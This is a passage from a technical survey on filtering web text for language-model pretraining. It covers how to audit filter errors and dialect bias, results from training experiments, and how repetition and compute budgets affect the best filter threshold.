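Part of the problem lies in the language model's ratings used to train the classifier. On a small set of style-sensitive pages, human scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's, so a classifier that reproduces its training labels may also reproduce their errors. Checking the classifier only against more labels from the same language model would not reveal those errors.

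### Where to look for each filter's mistakes

A negative filter's false removals cluster around its trigger words or its topic. An auditor can start with the triggers that remove the most text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, the five most frequent matches for the list of hate terms included "married to" and "of white", which are common in harmless sentences. The top five for C4's list included "dick", probably in part because it is also a man's name. A harm classifier has no word list, so an auditor can look instead at harmless text on the topic it targets, such as medical advice or reporting on abuse.

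A positive filter has no specific trigger to look up when it rejects a page. It wrongly removes the kinds of writing that its reference set lacks, so a rejected page may contain nothing objectionable. Someone reading cleaning companies' websites might agree with each rejection and still not notice that the corpus has lost most of its text about cleaning. The auditor therefore has to list the kinds of writing the model will need, find examples of each and check how many pass. Such a test of GPT-3's filter could easily have included poetry and plays.

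### When unequal removal is a fault

Unequal removal is sometimes intended. C4's list is supposed to remove more pages from pornography sites than from news sites, and FineWeb-Edu more shop pages than science lessons. Wettig and colleagues found that copying only FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats, without choosing the better pages within each, produced up to 84 per cent of its improvement in test scores. Removing the same share of every topic and format could therefore lose much of the filter's benefit. Lucy and colleagues add that some website owners don't want their text in training data anyway.

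This is a good reply to anyone who treats every gap in removal rates as bias, but it only covers gaps that come from the filter's purpose, and the rates alone can't show where a gap comes from. Suppose a harm filter catches every harmful page. In one group of 1,000 pages, 300 are harmful, and the filter also removes 2 per cent of the harmless ones, so the group loses 314 pages. In another group of 1,000, only 30 are harmful, but the filter removes 30 per cent of the harmless ones, so the group loses 321. The removal rates are nearly the same, but a reader who checked 50 random removed pages from each group would find about 2 harmless pages in the first and 45 in the second.

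A fair assessment of a harm filter should therefore compare the share of harmless pages that each group loses. Dodge and colleagues read removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay", but they report no similar check by dialect. The 42 per cent removal rate they found for African American English is a good reason to investigate the list's effect on that dialect, but it doesn't show how many of the removed pages were harmless.

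A check on a quality filter should compare pages that would be equally useful for the model's purpose. A gap is a fault if the filter treats two such pages differently because one sounds less like Wikipedia, or because its English text has a Chinese translation underneath. It is also a fault if the filter removes writing that the model's users need, even if it correctly applied its definition of quality. A developer who calls a corpus general-purpose has fewer excuses for such gaps than one building a model to answer science questions. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because any selection favours some kinds of language over others.

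A single threshold can also be too strict for one group of documents and too lenient for another when the groups differ in content. *propella-1* (2026), a paper on labelling documents for training data, compared six languages in FineWeb2 and found that the same pipeline left quite different mixtures of content in each. The paper attributes this mainly to differences in what people publish in each language, and recommends separate thresholds.

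Loosening a filter until the removal rates match doesn't necessarily fix the problem either. Deas and colleagues' annotators found features of African American English in some C4 documents, but judged 51 per cent of those documents unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Restoring more pages like these would bring the removal rates closer together without adding much of the language African Americans actually use, so a designer who wants that language would do better to look for new sources of it.

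## Testing filters by training models and setting how strict to be

Designers can find a filter's mistakes by reading the pages it discards, but to learn how much those mistakes affect the finished model, they have to train models with and without the filter and compare them.

### What makes the comparison fair

The models used to test a filter should differ only in their training text. The designer starts from one pool of documents, filters it at several thresholds, and trains the same kind of model on each filtered set for the same number of tokens. Testing several thresholds is necessary because a filter can improve the model when it removes a tenth of the pool but make it worse when it removes nine-tenths.

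Many experiments leave out a random-removal control, a model trained on a random sample the same size as the filtered text. If a filter leaves less text than the training run needs, the model has to read the same pages more than once, and its score then reflects both the choice of documents and the shortage of them. The control separates the two effects. Suppose a model scores 50 when trained on the unfiltered pool, 49 on the filtered half, and 47 on a random half. The filter seems to have lowered the score by one point, but the shortage of text lowered it by three and the choice of documents raised it by two. If the filter leaves more text than the run needs, the control is unnecessary, because the unfiltered model already reads a random sample of fresh pages.

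Some of the tests should not resemble the reference set. If a classifier was trained on instruction answers, a language model trained on the text it selects will probably do well on question-answering benchmarks, so the classifier's designer should also measure how well the model predicts fiction or conversation. Training at least one of the models twice, with different random seeds, shows how much scores vary by chance. Few published experiments meet all these conditions, mostly because each extra model is so expensive to train.

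### Both kinds of filter on the same text

Longpre and colleagues tested both a positive and a negative filter using models of 1.5 billion parameters. They started with a deduplicated version of C4 made without the usual obscenity-list filter. Their positive filter was PaLM's quality classifier, which scores text by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Their negative filter used toxicity scores from Perspective. They also built inverse filters, which discard the documents rated highest in quality or lowest in toxicity.

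After pretraining, they trained each model further on one set of questions and tested it on about 30 others. They used a similar method, with labelled examples of hateful or offensive text, to measure how well the models recognized toxicity. To measure toxic output, they had the models continue a range of prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. The table gives percentage changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered text, so a negative number in the last column means less toxic output.

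| Filter | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, lightest | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| Quality | 84% | +1.0 | +1.1 | +10.4 |
| Quality | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |
| Toxicity, lightest | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Toxicity | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
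| Toxicity | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

The retention rates seem to be percentages of tokens, because Longpre and colleagues' 78.6 per cent for C4's obscenity list is close to Dodge and colleagues' figure for tokens, not documents.

Quality filtering improved question answering at every threshold, and the lightest filter improved it most. A toxicity filter that kept 76 per cent of the text cut toxic output by a third, but toxicity filtering made the models worse at answering questions and recognising toxicity. In the toxicity-filter experiment, the model that recognised toxicity best was trained with the least toxic 8 per cent of the text removed. Toxicity filters may therefore be a poor choice for models built for content moderation.

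For Dolma, by contrast, the strictest toxicity threshold generally produced better models, perhaps partly because Soldaini and colleagues removed individual sentences instead of whole documents.

### Fewer documents or different ones

Longpre and colleagues didn't include a random-removal control, and they acknowledge that toxicity filtering may have hurt question answering simply by leaving less data. All their runs had the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, but on less varied text. The batch size and sequence length imply about 185 billion tokens per model, and C4 without the obscenity list holds about 198 billion before deduplication. The unfiltered model therefore went through most of its text about once, and the model with the strictest quality filter went through its text about twice.

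The inverse filters partly make up for the missing control. At one setting, the quality filter and its inverse each kept 73 per cent of the text, but question answering rose by 1.2 per cent with the quality filter and fell by 3.1 per cent with its inverse. The amount of text can't explain that difference. It also can't easily explain why a toxicity filter that kept 76 per cent of the text worsened results while a quality filter that kept slightly less improved them.

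The same group got a similar result when they removed one source at a time from the Pile and retrained the model. Removing code and mathematics, 19 per cent of the text, lowered question-answering performance by 0.1 per cent, while removing books, 7 per cent of the text, lowered it by 2.7 per cent.

The effects of quality filtering also varied by subject. The lightest filter raised scores on academic questions by 6.4 per cent, although the classifier rates academic writing poorly. That gain disappeared at the next stricter setting. Scores on questions about books fell at every threshold, by up to 6.7 per cent, although the classifier rates books highly. The book questions come from a single test, so that decline may not generalize.

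The rise in toxic output after quality filtering surprised Longpre and colleagues. It may have happened because books score well for quality and also contain a lot of profanity and sex. But removing the highest-quality text raised toxic output too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Some of the rise may be chance. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4, one for comparison with each filter. On prompts about gender, race and religion, the unfiltered model gave toxic continuations 3.4 per cent of the time in one set and 3.9 per cent in the other. Using the baseline from the toxicity experiment reduces the rise after quality filtering from between 7 and 11 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The fall after toxicity filtering is far too large for a change of baseline to remove it.

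### Toxic text can make a model easier to detoxify

All these measurements of toxic output come from models that had only been pretrained, but developers rarely release models without further training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied what happens when developers try to reduce toxicity after pretraining. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added enough text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. They trained each version twice.

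They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They prompted the models to use respectful language. They also tried steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations away from it while the model writes. The other methods were fine-tuning on good examples and preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

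| Treatment | Clean: toxicity | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after each treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, with far less damage to its general predictions. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10 per cent of the training data came from 4chan, and rose again at higher percentages.

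Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with its representations of other things, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those too. In a toy model with four internal dimensions, a feature's entanglement, measured as its largest overlap with any other feature, fell as they added examples of that feature. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the internal activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when the models' training data included 4chan, a statistically significant difference.

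The experiment did not control for the amount of training text. The models with 4chan text had more text in total, and no model received the same amount of extra clean text. The benefit also depends on someone steering the model. A company that runs its own model can do so every time, but a person who downloads the model can switch steering off and get the more toxic version. This problem is more serious for dangerous knowledge, which filters are meant to remove so that an attacker has nothing to restore.

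### Stricter filtering with the wrong reference set

After choosing a filter, a designer has to set its threshold. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter, including its random sampling rule, with an open imitation of WebText as the reference set, and ran it at six levels of strictness. A page that scores 0 has a 1 in 2 chance of being kept at the loosest setting and a 1 in 256 chance at the strictest. Depending on the setting, the filter discarded between 41 and 93 per cent of documents.

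Gao filtered enough of the crawl at each setting to get 40 gigabytes of text. The 1.3-billion-parameter models therefore all had the same amount of distinct text, so a shortage of data can't explain differences between them. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. The strictest setting was best on almost none of the tasks, though several tasks were too hard for these models to show any trend.

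Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people select for it. A page's similarity to WebText is a rough guide to its quality, but among the pages most like WebText, differences in score may reflect subject and style more than quality.

To check this, Gao estimated how much of each filtered set resembled books. The share stayed level until the filter discarded about 60 per cent of documents, then dropped sharply. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of passages from novels, started to fall at about 80 per cent. The share that resembled biomedical abstracts dropped earlier, shortly before accuracy on biomedical questions did. The drop in test accuracy is better evidence than the drop in book-like text, which is a little circular. The classifier used to measure book-like text was trained to tell books from WebText-like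 pages, so a filter that selects WebText-like pages would lower the estimate almost by design.

In the DataComp-LM experiments, by contrast, CORE scores kept improving up to the strictest cutoff. The difference is probably due to the reference set, since the DataComp-LM classifier trained on the same imitation of WebText that Gao used did worse than no classifier. A stricter threshold increases the influence of the reference set, so whether it helps or hurts depends on how well that set was chosen.

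### Repetition changes the best threshold

Gao could always filter more of the crawl to get another 40 gigabytes. A developer training a very large model may have no more crawl to filter, and with a strict threshold would then have to train on the same text more than once.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, tested filtering on models that learn to match images to captions. A standard filter kept the best tenth of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. When training covered 128 million examples, so that each filtered pair appeared ten times, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average over 18 tasks than the one trained on the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million examples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool scored higher. By then, training had repeated each pair about 35 times in the filtered set,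 or three or four times in the unfiltered pool.

The best threshold also changed with the length of training. In the shortest runs, keeping the top 10 to 20 per cent worked best and keeping 40 per cent worked worst. In the longest runs, which were 20 times as long, the order reversed.

Their model of this effect starts from the usual formula for how error *y* falls as the number of training examples *n* grows:

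*y* = *an*^*b* + *d*

Here *a* and *d* are positive constants, and *b* is negative. Better data has a more negative *b*, so the error falls faster. Goyal and colleagues add that *b* shrinks towards zero with repetition. For an example that the model has already seen *k* times, it becomes

*b* × (1/2)^(*k*/*τ*)

where *τ* is the number of repeats that halve its value. They estimate *b* and *τ* separately for each quality level, then calculate which mixture should work best for a given amount of training, without having to train on every mixture.

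The best threshold depends on how much computing the developer has, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that a good page is worth 10 units the first time a model reads it, that its value halves every four repeats, and that a mediocre page is worth 4 units when new. The sixth reading of the good page is worth 4.2 units and the seventh 3.5. A developer with enough computing for six passes over the good pages should use nothing else. With more computing, a looser filter is better, because new mediocre pages are worth more than a seventh pass over the good ones.

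The numbers from image-caption models don't carry over to language models. Developers often train image-caption models for 30 or 40 passes over the data, but language models for only a few. Image-caption models also learn to match captions by comparing examples with each other, and the number of comparisons increases as the pool grows.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, ran a similar comparison with language models, using DCLM-Baseline and the version of RefinedWeb it was selected from, which is ten times larger. Across a wide range of compute budgets, models trained for ten passes over DCLM-Baseline outperformed models trained on the same number of tokens in one pass over the larger corpus.

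That result depends on a change to the training settings. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero as it trains, which makes it less likely to memorise text. The table gives CORE scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for models of 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline.

| Passes over the text | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
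| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With the usual weight decay, ten passes did 0.061 worse than a single pass. Doubling the weight decay removed more than half of that gap. A comparison that holds every setting fixed can therefore be unfair to a strict filter, because the best settings for repeated text differ from those for fresh text.

Fang and colleagues also tried repeating individual documents. When they had trillions of tokens to choose from and needed 138 billion, using one copy of each of the best documents worked better than using up to four copies of a smaller number. When they had only 280 billion tokens, duplicates included, giving the highest-scoring documents up to five copies and lower-scoring ones fewer worked best. They expect that if text were much scarcer than computing power, a couple of passes over RefinedWeb would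 beat many passes over the more strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline.

### Training on the unfiltered crawl

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested that extreme case in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by asking how good a model can get on a fixed pool of text with unlimited computing. Testing this on the whole web would take too much computing, so they used their sample of about 670 million tokens from DataComp-LM's crawl and five filtered versions of it. The English, repetition and stop-word rules each produced one version. The fourth version applied all the RefinedWeb-style rules together, which left about 87 million tokens, and the fifth applied the full DataComp-LM pipeline, which left about 14 million.

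Models of different sizes were trained on each version of the crawl for increasingly long runs, with text repeated as needed and weight decay tuned. The main measure was the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic textbooks and stories. All three are cleaner than the unfiltered crawl, which therefore had no obvious advantage.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did as well when trained on the unfiltered crawl as when trained on the rule-filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes. Models with at least 330 million parameters did worse with the unfiltered crawl at first, but with enough training they did better with it than with any of the five filtered versions. Larger models reached that point sooner. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered crawl got the best result.

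Surprisingly, even the English filter made models worse at predicting English, although most of the text it removed was in other languages.

The DataComp-LM version was at an obvious disadvantage because 14 million tokens is very little for a model of any size. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto therefore increased it to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

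### Adding deliberate rubbish

The researchers then added text that no filter would keep. One kind was random sequences of 10,000 invented words, each three to eight letters long. The other was extra web pages with their words shuffled. In the most extreme test, they added eight times as much shuffled text as there was normal text.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. For larger models, the harm from random strings shrank towards nothing, and shuffled pages eventually helped. After about 11 billion training tokens, a model of 330 million parameters did better with shuffled pages than without them, except on the most extreme mixture, where it was still improving when training stopped. Shuffling keeps the same words together on a page, so a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are related.

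Shuffled text made predictions somewhat worse at the start of a document, where the model has too little context to distinguish shuffled words from ordered ones. The extra pages gave no advantage in predicting the first token.

They suggest that a large model can process bad text with components that don't interfere with the ones it uses for good text, while a small model lacks the capacity to keep them separate. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks. If the tasks' inputs are easy to tell apart and the model has enough capacity, it can learn every task perfectly. With less capacity, the tasks interfere with one another.

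### How much computing it would take

These pools are tiny, and on larger ones a model needs more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the unfiltered 670-million-token sample to beat its best result on the RefinedWeb-filtered version. It needed three passes over a 2-billion-token sample and ten over a 10-billion-token one. The pool grew 15-fold, while the training needed grew about 150-fold. An 80-million-parameter model never matched its filtered result on the largest pool. Larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, needed fewer passes.

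Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto extrapolated these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens of DataComp-LM's crawl in two ways. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumes four passes over the crawl. Both predict that the unfiltered crawl would overtake the crawl filtered by RefinedWeb-style rules at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

Despite the agreement, the two training runs would be very different. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so four passes over 240 trillion tokens would take 10³⁰ operations with a model of about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters for about 40 passes. The largest pool in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the crawl, so it is hard to be confident about either run.

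The researchers estimate that the largest known pretraining runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the predicted crossing point is about 2,000 times that. They cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing is the bottleneck, which, for a crawl of this size, has been true of every run so far.

Their main measure is loss, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. On three benchmarks of common sense and school science, the trends were similar but much noisier. They didn't test what happens after fine-tuning, or whether the models became more toxic. Small random samples contain fewer duplicates than the whole crawl. The crawl also ends before 2023, so it contains little AI-written text.

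False statements are harder for a model to learn to set aside than gibberish. Gibberish looks different from ordinary prose, but a page stating that Copenhagen is the capital of France looks like any other page about capitals. To see how common such pages are, the researchers searched the crawl for keywords from exam questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratio of supporting to contradicting pages was higher in the three other subjects they tested.

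A filter raises the share of pages with the correct answer only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong pages than of the right ones. If 92 pages give the right answer and 8 give a wrong one, a filter that keeps half of the right pages and a quarter of the wrong ones leaves 46 and 2, which raises the correct share from 92 to 96 per cent. A filter that judges only style might keep a tenth of each. The correct share would stay at 92 per cent, and the model would have a tenth as many pages to learn from.

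### Useful text in the lower tiers

Re-examining the documents a filter ranks poorly is less drastic than dropping the filter. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon with a private web corpus that an ensemble of three classifiers had sorted into 200 quality levels. Developers who use such rankings train mainly on the top level. The researchers examined the nine levels just below it and a much larger group further down that many pipelines would discard.

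A language model labelled 14 million pages for properties that a single quality score combines, and smaller models were then trained to label the rest. One property was timeliness, meaning how quickly a page's information goes out of date. The chosen filter kept pages that were written for readers with some education, involved several steps of reasoning and contained nothing that would go out of date. Only 10.3 per cent of the text in the nine upper levels passed.

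A model's loss here measures how badly it predicted the correct answers to test questions. On a set of hard mathematics problems, models trained on the filtered text had a loss 18 per cent lower than models trained on all the text from the same levels, and 11 per cent lower than models trained on the top level. On two programming tests, their loss was 14 per cent lower than that of models trained on the top level. Models trained on the top level still did better on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. Models trained on filtered text from the lower group also did better than those trained on the top level in programming, though not in mathematics.

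The comparison is somewhat biased toward the lower levels because the top level was unfiltered. When Varshney and colleagues applied the timeliness filter alone to the top level, its results improved too. They also chose the filter from 12 combinations based on the same five tests they used to judge it, although its advantage persisted in longer and shorter training runs.

The choice of tests matters even more here. News and opinion make up 89 per cent of the most time-sensitive text, and tests of mathematics or programming would not show that a model had lost them. The filter recovers useful text for mathematics and programming, but it would be a poor choice for a model meant to discuss politics. Varshney and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their tests, with strict filters generally doing better on reasoning and looser ones on general knowledge. They suggest using looser filters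 early in training and stricter ones later.

### Matching strictness to computing and text

Most of these results are consistent once we account for whether a training run is short of compute or short of text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) writes the total number of training tokens as *D* = *U* × *E*, where *U* is the number of distinct tokens and *E* is the number of passes over them, and notes that the classic formulas for predicting a model's loss use only *D*. A strict filter lowers *U*. If a developer has far more text than the run can use, *E* stays at 1 and the only drawback is the effort of running the filter. If text is short, *E* rises and the model learns less from each pass.

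*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes runs limited by compute, by data and by model size, and the filtering experiments include all three. Strict filtering worked best in the DataComp-LM runs, which had more text than they needed. In the long runs on 670 million tokens, text was scarce and the unfiltered crawl worked best. The 15-million-parameter model was too small to benefit from the unfiltered crawl, however long it trained.

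A designer can use the same equation to find the strictest threshold a run can afford. If the pool holds *P* distinct tokens and the model can make *E* passes without losing much, the filter has to keep at least *D*/(*E* × *P*) of the tokens. Earlier research on repetition, which both Fang and colleagues and Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto cite, found little loss up to about four passes. The results of Fang and colleagues suggest that ten can be acceptable with more weight decay. For a pool of 20 trillion distinct tokens, the minimum retention rates are:

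| Training tokens | Minimum kept, four passes | Minimum kept, ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 2.5% | 1% |
| 15 trillion | 19% | 7.5% |
| 60 trillion | 75% | 30% |

These are lower limits, and the best rate may be well above them. A filter with a reference set like Gao's can be too strict even when text is plentiful.

The argument doesn't apply to filters against toxicity or dangerous knowledge, whose purpose isn't to save computing. More computing probably makes it harder to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering, because a model that can learn from shuffled web pages can presumably also learn from the few harmful documents that a filter misses.

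Small experiments can easily lead designers to choose too strict a filter. A test model trained on 30 billion tokens from a filtered corpus of 3 trillion never repeats a page, so a strict threshold appears to have no drawback. The full-sized model might have to train on that corpus five times. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto avoided this problem by shrinking the pool before they filtered it, which kept the relative sizes of the filtered and unfiltered text the same. A designer whose final run will make five passes over the filtered text can do the same by running the 30-billion-token test on a filtered sample of 6 billion tokens.
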